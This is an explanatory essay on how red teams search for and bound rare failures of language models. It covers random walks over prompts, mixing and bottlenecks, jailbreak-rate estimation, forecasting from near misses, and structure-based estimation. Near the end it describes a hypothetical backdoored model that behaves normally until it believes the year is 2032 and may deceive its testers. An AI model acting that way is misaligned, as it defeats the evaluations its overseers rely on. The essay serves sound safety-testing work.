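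The imbalance may be worst at the start of a red team's search. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a human-written text was at first much harder to predict from its paraphrase than the paraphrase was from the text, and the gap closed only after several rounds of paraphrasing. A tester can check for imbalance by counting moves in both directions. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) does this for agents built on language models, and includes an agent for which the balance fails.

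Prompt length causes a different problem. The walk that Nando Tezoh and colleagues use can insert and delete tokens. If all prompts up to some maximum length are equally likely and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, only about one prompt in 50,000 is shorter than the maximum. Without a maximum, no uniform distribution exists. A π that favours short prompts avoids this, but the mixing time is still infinite if each step changes the length by only a token or two, because mixing time is defined by the worst start. A walk that starts from a million tokens needs at least several hundred thousand steps to reach an ordinary length, and longer starts need more. The tester has to set a maximum length or state where the walk starts.

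An attacker who remembers the last few prompts still follows a finite Markov chain, if each state is a list of those prompts. But memory doesn't necessarily widen the search. When Wang and colleagues showed the model the two latest versions it had written and asked for something different from both, it began to cycle through three versions instead of two. Hitting time is still defined for an attacker who remembers every prompt, although mixing time is not.

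If the system can respond differently to the same prompt, A has no sharp edge. Treating each prompt and its response as a single state restores the edge, but the acceptance rule often uses an average over several responses, and noise in that average can create traps. Suppose every prompt fails 10% of the time, the score is the share of failures in ten responses, T = 0.05, and the walk keeps the score each prompt had when it was accepted, as in the method of Deng and colleagues. Once the walk accepts a prompt that happened to fail five times, it will stay there for about 200 steps, even though every prompt is equally likely to fail. The trap disappears if the tester scores the prompt again.

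An agent can take actions that no further input can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file, so the chain can't get from every state to every other. In a sandbox, the tester can instead treat the whole run as one state. The walk over completions by Dorman and colleagues already does this, and physicists call the method transition path sampling. To regrow an agent's run from a point partway through, the tester would have to restore the files, accounts and messages as they were at that point, which is rarely possible on a live system.

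### Grouping prompts by behaviour

One response to the objection is to build the graph on kinds of behaviour, much as fuzzers use program paths as states. Behaviour is a property of the system, and there are far fewer kinds of behaviour than prompts. But the moves between behaviours still depend on how the tester changes prompts, and grouping prompts by behaviour can hide a bottleneck.

Suppose s is one in a million in the two-language walk, and we record only whether each prompt works or fails. In equilibrium, two thirds of the working prompts are English. The probability that the next prompt fails is one in two million from a working English prompt and about one half from a working Welsh one. The average over all working prompts is about 1/6, so a graph with only two states, "works" and "fails", predicts a failure after about six steps on average, whereas a walk that starts in English takes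 about a million.

Splitting the working prompts by language makes the graph exact, since all English prompts have the same chances of leading to each group. But to choose this split, the tester must already suspect that language matters. Other labels may not help. *Diverse Prompts* (2025) sorts prompts into cells by traits such as length and the number of worked examples, and reports correlations with performance of only about −0.21 to −0.24 on some tasks, so prompts in the same cell can behave very differently.

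If the tester weights the moves by how often they occur in equilibrium, any set of behaviours has exactly the same conductance as the set of all prompts that produce them. Any bottleneck in the graph of behaviours is therefore a real bottleneck of the walk, but the walk may also have bottlenecks that the graph does not show.

A tester can also take the edges from the record of a search. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds such graphs for language models that design algorithms. Each node is an algorithm, and each edge is a change the model made. The paper finds landscapes with many separate peaks. But such a graph describes the moves this search made, and another model might propose different ones.

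### Learning a geometry

*SCARCE* runs the target's responses through Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and uses Llama Guard's internal activations as coordinates for measuring distance. A "ruler" scores how close each point lies to known jailbreaks, and subset simulation keeps about the top tenth of the samples in each round.

Subset simulation can take far fewer samples than independent sampling. With N independent draws, the relative error for a failure of probability p is about 1/√(Np), so estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million draws. Subset simulation needs five rounds of 20,000 samples, or 100,000 in total.

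The test used attacks that a language model rewrote over 20 turns against Llama 3.1, and assumed that between one user in 1,000 and one in ten was such an attacker. The choice of ruler made an enormous difference:

| Ruler | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| Position along the direction in which the points vary most | 2.6% |
| Position along the line from safe responses to jailbreaks | 2.8% |
| Distance from the centre of the jailbreaks, adjusted for their spread | 56.6% |
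| The same line from safe to jailbreak, rotated by 90 degrees | about 4,000% |

The rotated line had been the best measure in an earlier test on images of handwritten digits. Increasing the number of samples from 20,000 to 500,000 did not correct the estimate from the adjusted distance, which stayed at about 0.7 times the reference value.

The 2.6% error is measured against a reference that is itself uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be larger. Small mistakes about ordinary users can also distort the estimate greatly. With 999 ordinary users for each attacker, the estimate doubles if responses to ordinary users cross the ruler's threshold at a thousandth of the rate for attackers.

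The scores above the threshold never match the jailbreaks perfectly, so *SCARCE* multiplies the estimate by a correction calculated from labelled examples. When the researchers switched to a different style of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, and a new one reduced it to 2.9%. But the new correction requires labelled jailbreaks in the new style, which a tester looking for an unknown kind of failure doesn't have.

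The learned geometry also does not ensure that the walks mix adequately. *SCARCE* guarantees that, with 95% probability, its estimate is at most 20 times the target probability. The guarantee assumes that the walks satisfy detailed balance and mix adequately, and it limits only overestimates. If the walks miss a whole cluster of jailbreaks, the estimate is too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety test.

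### Using several operators

A tester can instead accept that adjacency is a design choice and combine several operators. Suppose each operator, with its own acceptance step, keeps the same π, and the walk picks operator i with a fixed probability ωᵢ. Then for every set S,

Φ(S) = ω₁Φ₁(S) + ω₂Φ₂(S) + …

A severe bottleneck for the combined walk must therefore be a severe one for every operator it uses often. If 99% of steps each have a one-in-a-million chance of switching language and the other 1% always switch, the search from English takes about 102 steps instead of a million.

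*Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) describes a walk of this kind, which combines local edits with fresh draws from a fixed generator. The walk keeps its target distribution exact only under strict conditions. If the current prompt influences which operator the walk picks, the acceptance ratio must include the probability of that choice. The ratio must also use the probabilities with which the model actually samples the text, including the probability of the token that ends it. This rules out the common practice of sampling only from the most probable tokens, unless the ratio accounts for it.

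The operators also need different blind spots. Wang and colleagues alternated among four paraphrasing instructions in one experiment and four models in another, and the cycle of two versions persisted both times. All of these operators preserved the meaning and evidently tended toward similar wordings. A translator and a single-word editor would complement each other better than two paraphrasers would. Combining different kinds of operators is probably the best available reply for a red team that wants to find failures, though it can only cover kinds of change that somebody has thought of.

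### Drawing without a graph

The most direct response is to drop the graph and draw prompts independently from a stated distribution. Prompts then have no neighbours, so no prompt can lie behind a bottleneck. But the search can no longer build on partial progress, which made the crash on "bad!" much easier to find.

The tester also needs a source for the distribution. If a language model writes the prompts and produces Welsh one time in a million, the two-language example takes 2 million independent draws on average, even longer than the slow walk. The search is now slow because the generator rarely writes Welsh, rather than because of a bottleneck between the languages. This is still an improvement, because the tester can count the Welsh prompts in a sample and see that there are almost none. If a walk has produced only English, the tester can't tell whether Welsh is rare or just hard to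 reach.

### Claims that hold for more than one proposal

A theorem about bottlenecks applies fully to a search whose proposal, acceptance rule and π are stated. If none of these is stated, the claim that a model's failures are "poorly connected" has no definite meaning. Some claims fall between these two cases because they hold for a whole class of proposals.

Rarity needs no graph, since the bound of (t + 1)π(A) for a walk that starts in equilibrium holds whatever its moves.

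Some bottlenecks depend only on which moves are possible, and not on how often the walk makes them. Let ∂S be the prompts in S from which a single move can lead out. A walk can leave S only from ∂S, so

Φ(S) ≤ π(∂S)/π(S).

On one side of the dumbbell, the boundary ∂S is one vertex in 1,000. A tester could raise the conductance from about one in a million to at most about one in 1,000 by choosing the bridge more often. The tester would have to add edges or change π to raise it further. For prompts, the same bound applies to every walk that replaces one word at a time.

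A system can also create barriers for a whole class of edits. Suppose that every route of single-word changes between two failures passes through a prompt that the model safely refuses. Then a walk that makes only such changes must accept a refused prompt to get from one failure to the other, whatever its probabilities. This barrier is a fact about the model, but relative to single-word changes, which are a simple and natural kind of edit. Finding the same barrier for paraphrases, translations and changes of strategy would be much stronger evidence that it comes from the model rather than the tester's way of searching.

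## What a search that finds nothing shows

Even if a tester states the distribution, the proposal and the acceptance rule, a search that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only if we know how many independent draws the search was equivalent to. For a random walk, that number depends on correlations between steps, which may not be detectable in a run that finds no failures.

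### Zero failures in independent draws

If the failure rate is p, N independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. With N = 10,000, this probability falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, more than 95% of tests this size would find a failure, so if a test finds none, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3 in 10,000. For other test sizes, the bound is about 3/N, or 4.6/N at 99% confidence.

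A bound of 3 in 10,000 still allows 300,000 failures in a billion requests. To lower the bound to one in ten million, the tester needs about 30 million draws without a failure.

The bound also covers only failures that the judge recognizes. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. Repeated responses can also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a tester draws 100 prompts and samples 100 responses to each. If each prompt either always causes a failure or never does, the 10,000 responses count as only 100 draws, and the bound is 3%.

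The bound also applies only to the prompt distribution that was searched, so finding no failures on English prompts gives no bound for Welsh ones. Eshra and colleagues define a failure probability for a model and a stated prompt distribution together, and they warn against reading their figures as rates in deployment. Their estimates varied substantially between prompt distributions.

### Effective sample size

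Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, put a walk's wait for a fresh draw, one that behaves as if it were independent of the current state, at roughly the mixing time. Statisticians usually work with the effective sample size,

N_eff = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)),

where ρₖ is the correlation between the values of some quantity k steps apart. If ρ₁ is 0.99 and the correlation shrinks by another 1% with every further step, the ρ's add up to 99. The walk then gives one effective draw in about 200 steps. A run of 10,000 steps counts as 50 draws, and if it finds no failure, the bound is about 6%.

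This is only a rule of thumb, because effective sample size describes the error of an average, not the chance of a clean run. If a reversible walk starts in equilibrium and has relaxation time r, the probability that it misses a region A for N steps is provably at most (1 − π(A)/r)^N, so a clean run bounds π(A) at about 3r/N. If the slowest-fading pattern in the chain fades by 1% per step, r is 100 and the bound is 3%.

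Both calculations depend on the slowest-decaying correlation, which a tester can't estimate from a run with no failures. The failure indicator is 1 when a prompt produces a failure and 0 otherwise, so in such a run every value is 0. Its variance is then also 0, and the formula for its correlation gives 0/0. The tester has to measure something else, such as response length, which may lose its correlation much sooner than the failure indicator does.

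For example, suppose a search takes 10,000 steps on the left of the dumbbell and finds no failures. The dumbbell's relaxation time is about 500,000 steps, so the bound 3r/N is far above 100% and doesn't rule out any failure rate. Successive positions on the left are almost independent, so the steps look like 10,000 independent draws, which would give a bound of 3 in 10,000. But if every vertex on the far side fails, the true rate is one half. A valid bound of 3 in 10,000 would take 5 billion steps.

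Importance sampling has the same problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses an effective sample size, computed from the importance weights, to guide its training, but says that these weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". The paper also tests the walk over completions that Dorman and colleagues use, and the walk found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000. A tester who did not know those probabilities would have recorded only that the search found nothing.

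### Comparing several walks

To compute the Gelman–Rubin statistic, the tester starts walks in different places and records a quantity, such as response length, at every step. Let W be the average variance within the walks, and B the variance of the walks' averages. For long walks the statistic is approximately

R̂ = √(1 + B/W).

If all the walks have converged, their averages nearly agree and R̂ is close to 1. The limit of 1.1 that Dorman and colleagues used allows B to be up to 21% of W.

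Suppose that responses to English prompts average 300 tokens and responses to Welsh prompts average 200, with a standard deviation of 50 in each language, and that no walk ever switches language. With two walks in each language, B is about 3,300 and W is 2,500, so R̂ is 1.53 and the tester notices the problem. If all four walks start in English, R̂ is close to 1 because they all average about 300 tokens. R̂ is also close to 1 if two walks start in each language but responses in both languages have the same average length. Computing R̂ from the failure indicator doesn't reveal the problem either, since B and W are both 0 in a search that finds no failures.

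Using more starting points gives a modest guarantee. If m walks start from independent draws from π and none of the starting prompts fails, the failure rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence, however badly the walks mix. With 10,000 queries, a single walk gives no useful bound this way, 100 walks of 100 prompts each give a bound of 3%, and 10,000 independent draws give 0.03%.

The same argument applies to separated regions. If a walk that starts in a separated region containing failures would almost certainly find them, then 100 walks that find none put an upper bound of about 3% on the combined probability of all such regions. As with restarts, the seeds must be drawn from π.

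### Why no general test of mixing is cheap

Hsu and colleagues show how to compute a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single walk, assuming only that the chain is finite, reversible and able to converge. Their method needs a long record, and they prove that any method does. Even with two states, reliably estimating the spectral gap can take about 1/π_min steps, where π_min is the probability of the rarer state. If π_min is one in ten million and the walk has fewer than 2.5 million steps, then for any method there is a chain on which its estimate of the gap is wrong by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8. This is because the walk may never have visited the rare state, in which case the record can't show how long a visit would last.

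The problem is harder with many states, even if all are about equally likely. With d states and a spectral gap of γ, some chains require on the order of d·log(d)/γ steps. For 2,000 states and a gap as small as the dumbbell's, that is several billion steps, up to a constant factor. Hsu and colleagues note that testing is easier if the observer can reset the chain to any chosen state. A red team can usually do that, but it still has to think of a prompt on the other side of the bottleneck.

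Knowing the exact rule of the walk does not solve the problem either. In *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) give the tester the rule as a circuit that computes the next state from the current one and some random bits. The tester also gets a correct upper limit on the mixing time, and only has to distinguish a chain that is close to equilibrium after t steps from one that is still far from it after several times as many steps.

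Even this easier problem is coNP-hard when the walk can start anywhere. This means a fast method for it would also give a fast method for deciding whether any given logical puzzle has no solution, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

A simple chain shows the connection. Its states are the possible answers to a puzzle. The walk jumps to a random state at each step, except that from a correct answer it jumps only one time in a million. The chain mixes in one step if the puzzle has no correct answer, but needs more than a million steps if there is exactly one and the walk starts there. So to know how fast the chain mixes, we have to know whether the puzzle has a solution.

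Fixing the starting state makes the problem easier, but Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that it is still as hard as a class of problems for which computer scientists expect no fast algorithm. If the mixing time may be exponentially long, the problem becomes harder still. These are worst-case results, so a red team can't expect an efficient diagnostic that works for every search, but it can still analyse a particular chain. For example, there is a short proof that the walk that replaces tokens uniformly mixes fast.

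### The chance that the next test shows something new

A clean search may still produce responses of many kinds, and their counts indicate how much remains unseen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as wartime codebreakers, found a simple estimate. The chance that the next draw is of a new kind is about

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of draws).

Here is an invented result of 1,000 independent draws:

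| Kind of response | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Refusal | 700 |
| Safe answer | 250 |
| Request for clarification | 44 |
| Answer in the wrong language | 2 |
| Empty response | 2 |
| Poem | 1 |
| Computer code | 1 |

Two kinds of response, the poem and the computer code, appeared only once each, so the Good–Turing estimate is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. This is the probability that a response picked at random from the 1,000 is of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 999.

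The 0.2% is the combined probability of all unseen kinds, however many there are. If any failure would count as a new kind, 0.2% is also a rough upper limit on the chance that the next test fails. Because the estimate is based on only two kinds, the true figure could easily be two or three times as high.

The estimate depends on how the tester sorts responses into kinds. If every difference in wording counts as a new kind, nearly all kinds appear only once and the estimate is close to 100%. If the only kinds are "safe" and "failed", a test with no failures gives an estimate of 0, which is less informative than the bound of 3/N.

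Good–Turing also assumes independent draws from one distribution. A walk of 10,000 steps on one side of the dumbbell visits each of that side's 1,000 vertices about ten times. On average, it visits fewer than one vertex exactly once, so the estimate of the unseen probability is usually 0 or one in 10,000, although half of the stationary probability is across the bridge.

### Forecasting from prompts that have not failed

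A prompt that passes a single trial may still have a measurable probability of failing. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast failures that their tests did not produce. If the failure is one specific answer, the tester can calculate its elicitation probability without sampling by multiplying the model's probabilities for the answer's tokens. Otherwise, the tester has to sample many responses to each prompt.

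Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. This pattern is plausible because the largest values of many kinds of random quantity follow the same type of distribution. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and extend the curve to larger n.

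For example, suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. The logarithm of Q has then shrunk in magnitude by a third as n grew tenfold. If this continues, Q(10,000) is about 1 in 460 and Q(100,000) about 1 in 60. Testing each of the 1,000 prompts once would very probably have produced no failure, but the forecast implies that some prompts fail fairly often.

In the main test, Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in a test that went from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the errors were very large.

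About 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries' scores. The simpler method does worse because it uses mostly ordinary queries to predict extreme ones.

The forecasts can also help plan a search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap attack model or fewer from an expensive one. Choices based on the forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

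The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. A separate group of failures can break the second assumption even when the first holds. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses Base64, and the model fails half of the time on each of those queries. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of them. The curve is then fitted only to ordinary queries, and in the example above it predicts a highest elicitation probability of about 1 in 60 among 100,000 queries. But those 100,000 queries would include about five that use Base64, each with an elicitation probability of 1 in 2.

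### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A method from May 2026 gets its near misses by changing the model instead of the prompt. It needs a less safe version, for example one in which researchers have disabled the tendency to refuse. For every token, the method blends the logits of the two models:

blended logit = α·(original logit) + (1 − α)·(less safe logit).

The blend is the less safe model at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. The tester measures how often various blends comply with a harmful request, fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extends the line to α = 1. If the rates are 10%, 1% and 0.1% at α = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the forecast for the original model is one in a million.

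The researchers tried this on Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They took harmful requests that the model had not complied with in any of 100 responses, and tried to predict which would lead to at least one harmful answer in 100,000. The method sorted the requests as accurately as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. Importance sampling, which had saved Angell and colleagues a factor of ten in their own tests, did worse here. This test measures how well the method separates the two groups, which is easier than estimating the rates correctly.

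The straight line has been observed but not proved. There is some reason to expect it for a single fixed response, because the response's log probability under the blend is a weighted average of its log probabilities under the two models, plus corrections that make the token probabilities add up to 1. But many different responses usually count as the same failure, and the less safe model may favour different ones from the original.

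A commenter illustrated this with insults. Suppose the less safe model often calls users numbskulls but almost never buffoons, while the original model says "numbskull" once in a million responses and "buffoon" once in 100,000. Nearly all the insults in the blends are "numbskull", so the line gives a forecast of one in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million. The missing "buffoon" responses are a separated region in the space of responses. Moving towards the less safe model makes "numbskull" common without making "buffoon" any easier to find.

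The commenter suggested limiting the factor by which the blend can raise any token's probability over the original model's. If the limits for a whole response multiply to at most 1,000, no event can become more than 1,000 times as likely. An insult rate of 1% in the blend would then mean that the original model's rate is at least one in 100,000. This could turn a clean search into evidence that a failure exists, but it gives only a minimum rate, so a blend without insults would not rule out insults in the original.

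### Estimating from inside the model

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk about work at the Alignment Research Center, uses as its main example a model that behaves normally until it believes the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates in newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit. Every test would then find no failure. There might be no near misses either, so neither of the two extrapolations would have any data to extrapolate from.

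Hilton suggests randomizing the details that are hard to forge, such as the president's name, so that at least a few of the possible documents would be convincing. The tester then estimates the failure rate from the model's structure instead of searching for one of those documents. For example, if three neurons each check one detail and the model fails only when all three are active, an algorithm could detect this without being given a document that activates them all.

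The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. The failure has probability 10^−18, so a direct search would need about 10^18 samples to find one, but about 3 million are enough to measure the conditions separately. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* has an example with 20 features, each active 1% of the time. If they were independent, all 20 would be active together with probability 10^−40.

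This approach rests on a rule in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that researchers should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, a clean search of 10,000 prompts is evidence only about those 10,000, unless something in the model's structure explains why other prompts should also pass. Random samples are usually representative, but the paper argues for a stricter standard because training has shaped the model to look good, and quite possibly to deceive its testers.

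The most concrete success so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate how often an output of a simple layered network exceeds a threshold. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how means, correlations and some more complicated statistics change from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network.

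For networks 256 neurons wide with four hidden layers, the calculation took about as much compute as running 5,695 samples. Its typical error was below 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000. Wu and colleagues found that sampling does worse than guessing zero at that level. A set of 5,695 samples usually contains no failure, and when it contains one, the estimate is 100 times too high.

The guarantees cover only random networks. In the tests for average output, the advantage over sampling shrank with depth, and at eight hidden layers the most detailed calculations did worse than sampling. On small trained language models, Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation had done worse than importance sampling. The researcher at the Center lists real input distributions as an unsolved problem, and writes that the Center has not yet fully understood any non-trivial case of finding structure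 in a trained model and using it in an estimate.

These estimates assume that the features activate independently, so they could be wrong if there is a separated failure region. If one trigger, such as the date, activates all 20 features together for one input in a million, the failure rate is at least one in a million, not 10^−40. To estimate this rate correctly, the method would first have to find the trigger in the network. That could still be easier than finding an input that sets it off, but nobody has shown this for a model of practical size.

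### What to report after a clean search

The sentence "we found no failures in 10,000 attempts" could describe 10,000 independent draws or one walk that never left its first topic. A reader needs more details to know what the result is worth:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Prompt distribution, or the walk's target π | Any bound on the failure rate applies only to this distribution |
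| Proposals and acceptance rule | Together they determine the bottlenecks |
| Number and source of seeds | Independent seeds give a bound even if the walks mix badly |
| Number and length of runs | Many short runs and one long run can use the same number of queries but support different bounds |
| Diagnostics, and the quantities they used | Walks can agree on response length while differing in language or topic |
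| The failure test and how often it misses | Missed failures raise the bound |

Suppose a report describes 100 walks of 100 steps each. The seeds were random prompts from a month of English traffic, and each step changed one word. The judge catches about 80% of failures, and R̂ for response length was 1.02. The reader can work out that the seeds alone bound the failure rate for that traffic at a little under 4%, and that the low R̂ doesn't justify treating the search as 10,000 draws. The reader can also see that the search tested no Welsh prompts and had no easy way to reach any.

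A tester can also check whether the search finds a harmless behaviour that is known to exist. The tester measures the behaviour's frequency with independent draws, then runs the walk from the usual seeds. If the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 draws and the walk misses it in 100,000 steps, then failing to find dangerous behaviour of similar frequency is weak evidence that there is none. If the walk finds the harmless behaviour quickly, a search that finds no dangerous behaviour is more credible, but only for failures about as easy to reach as the test behaviour.
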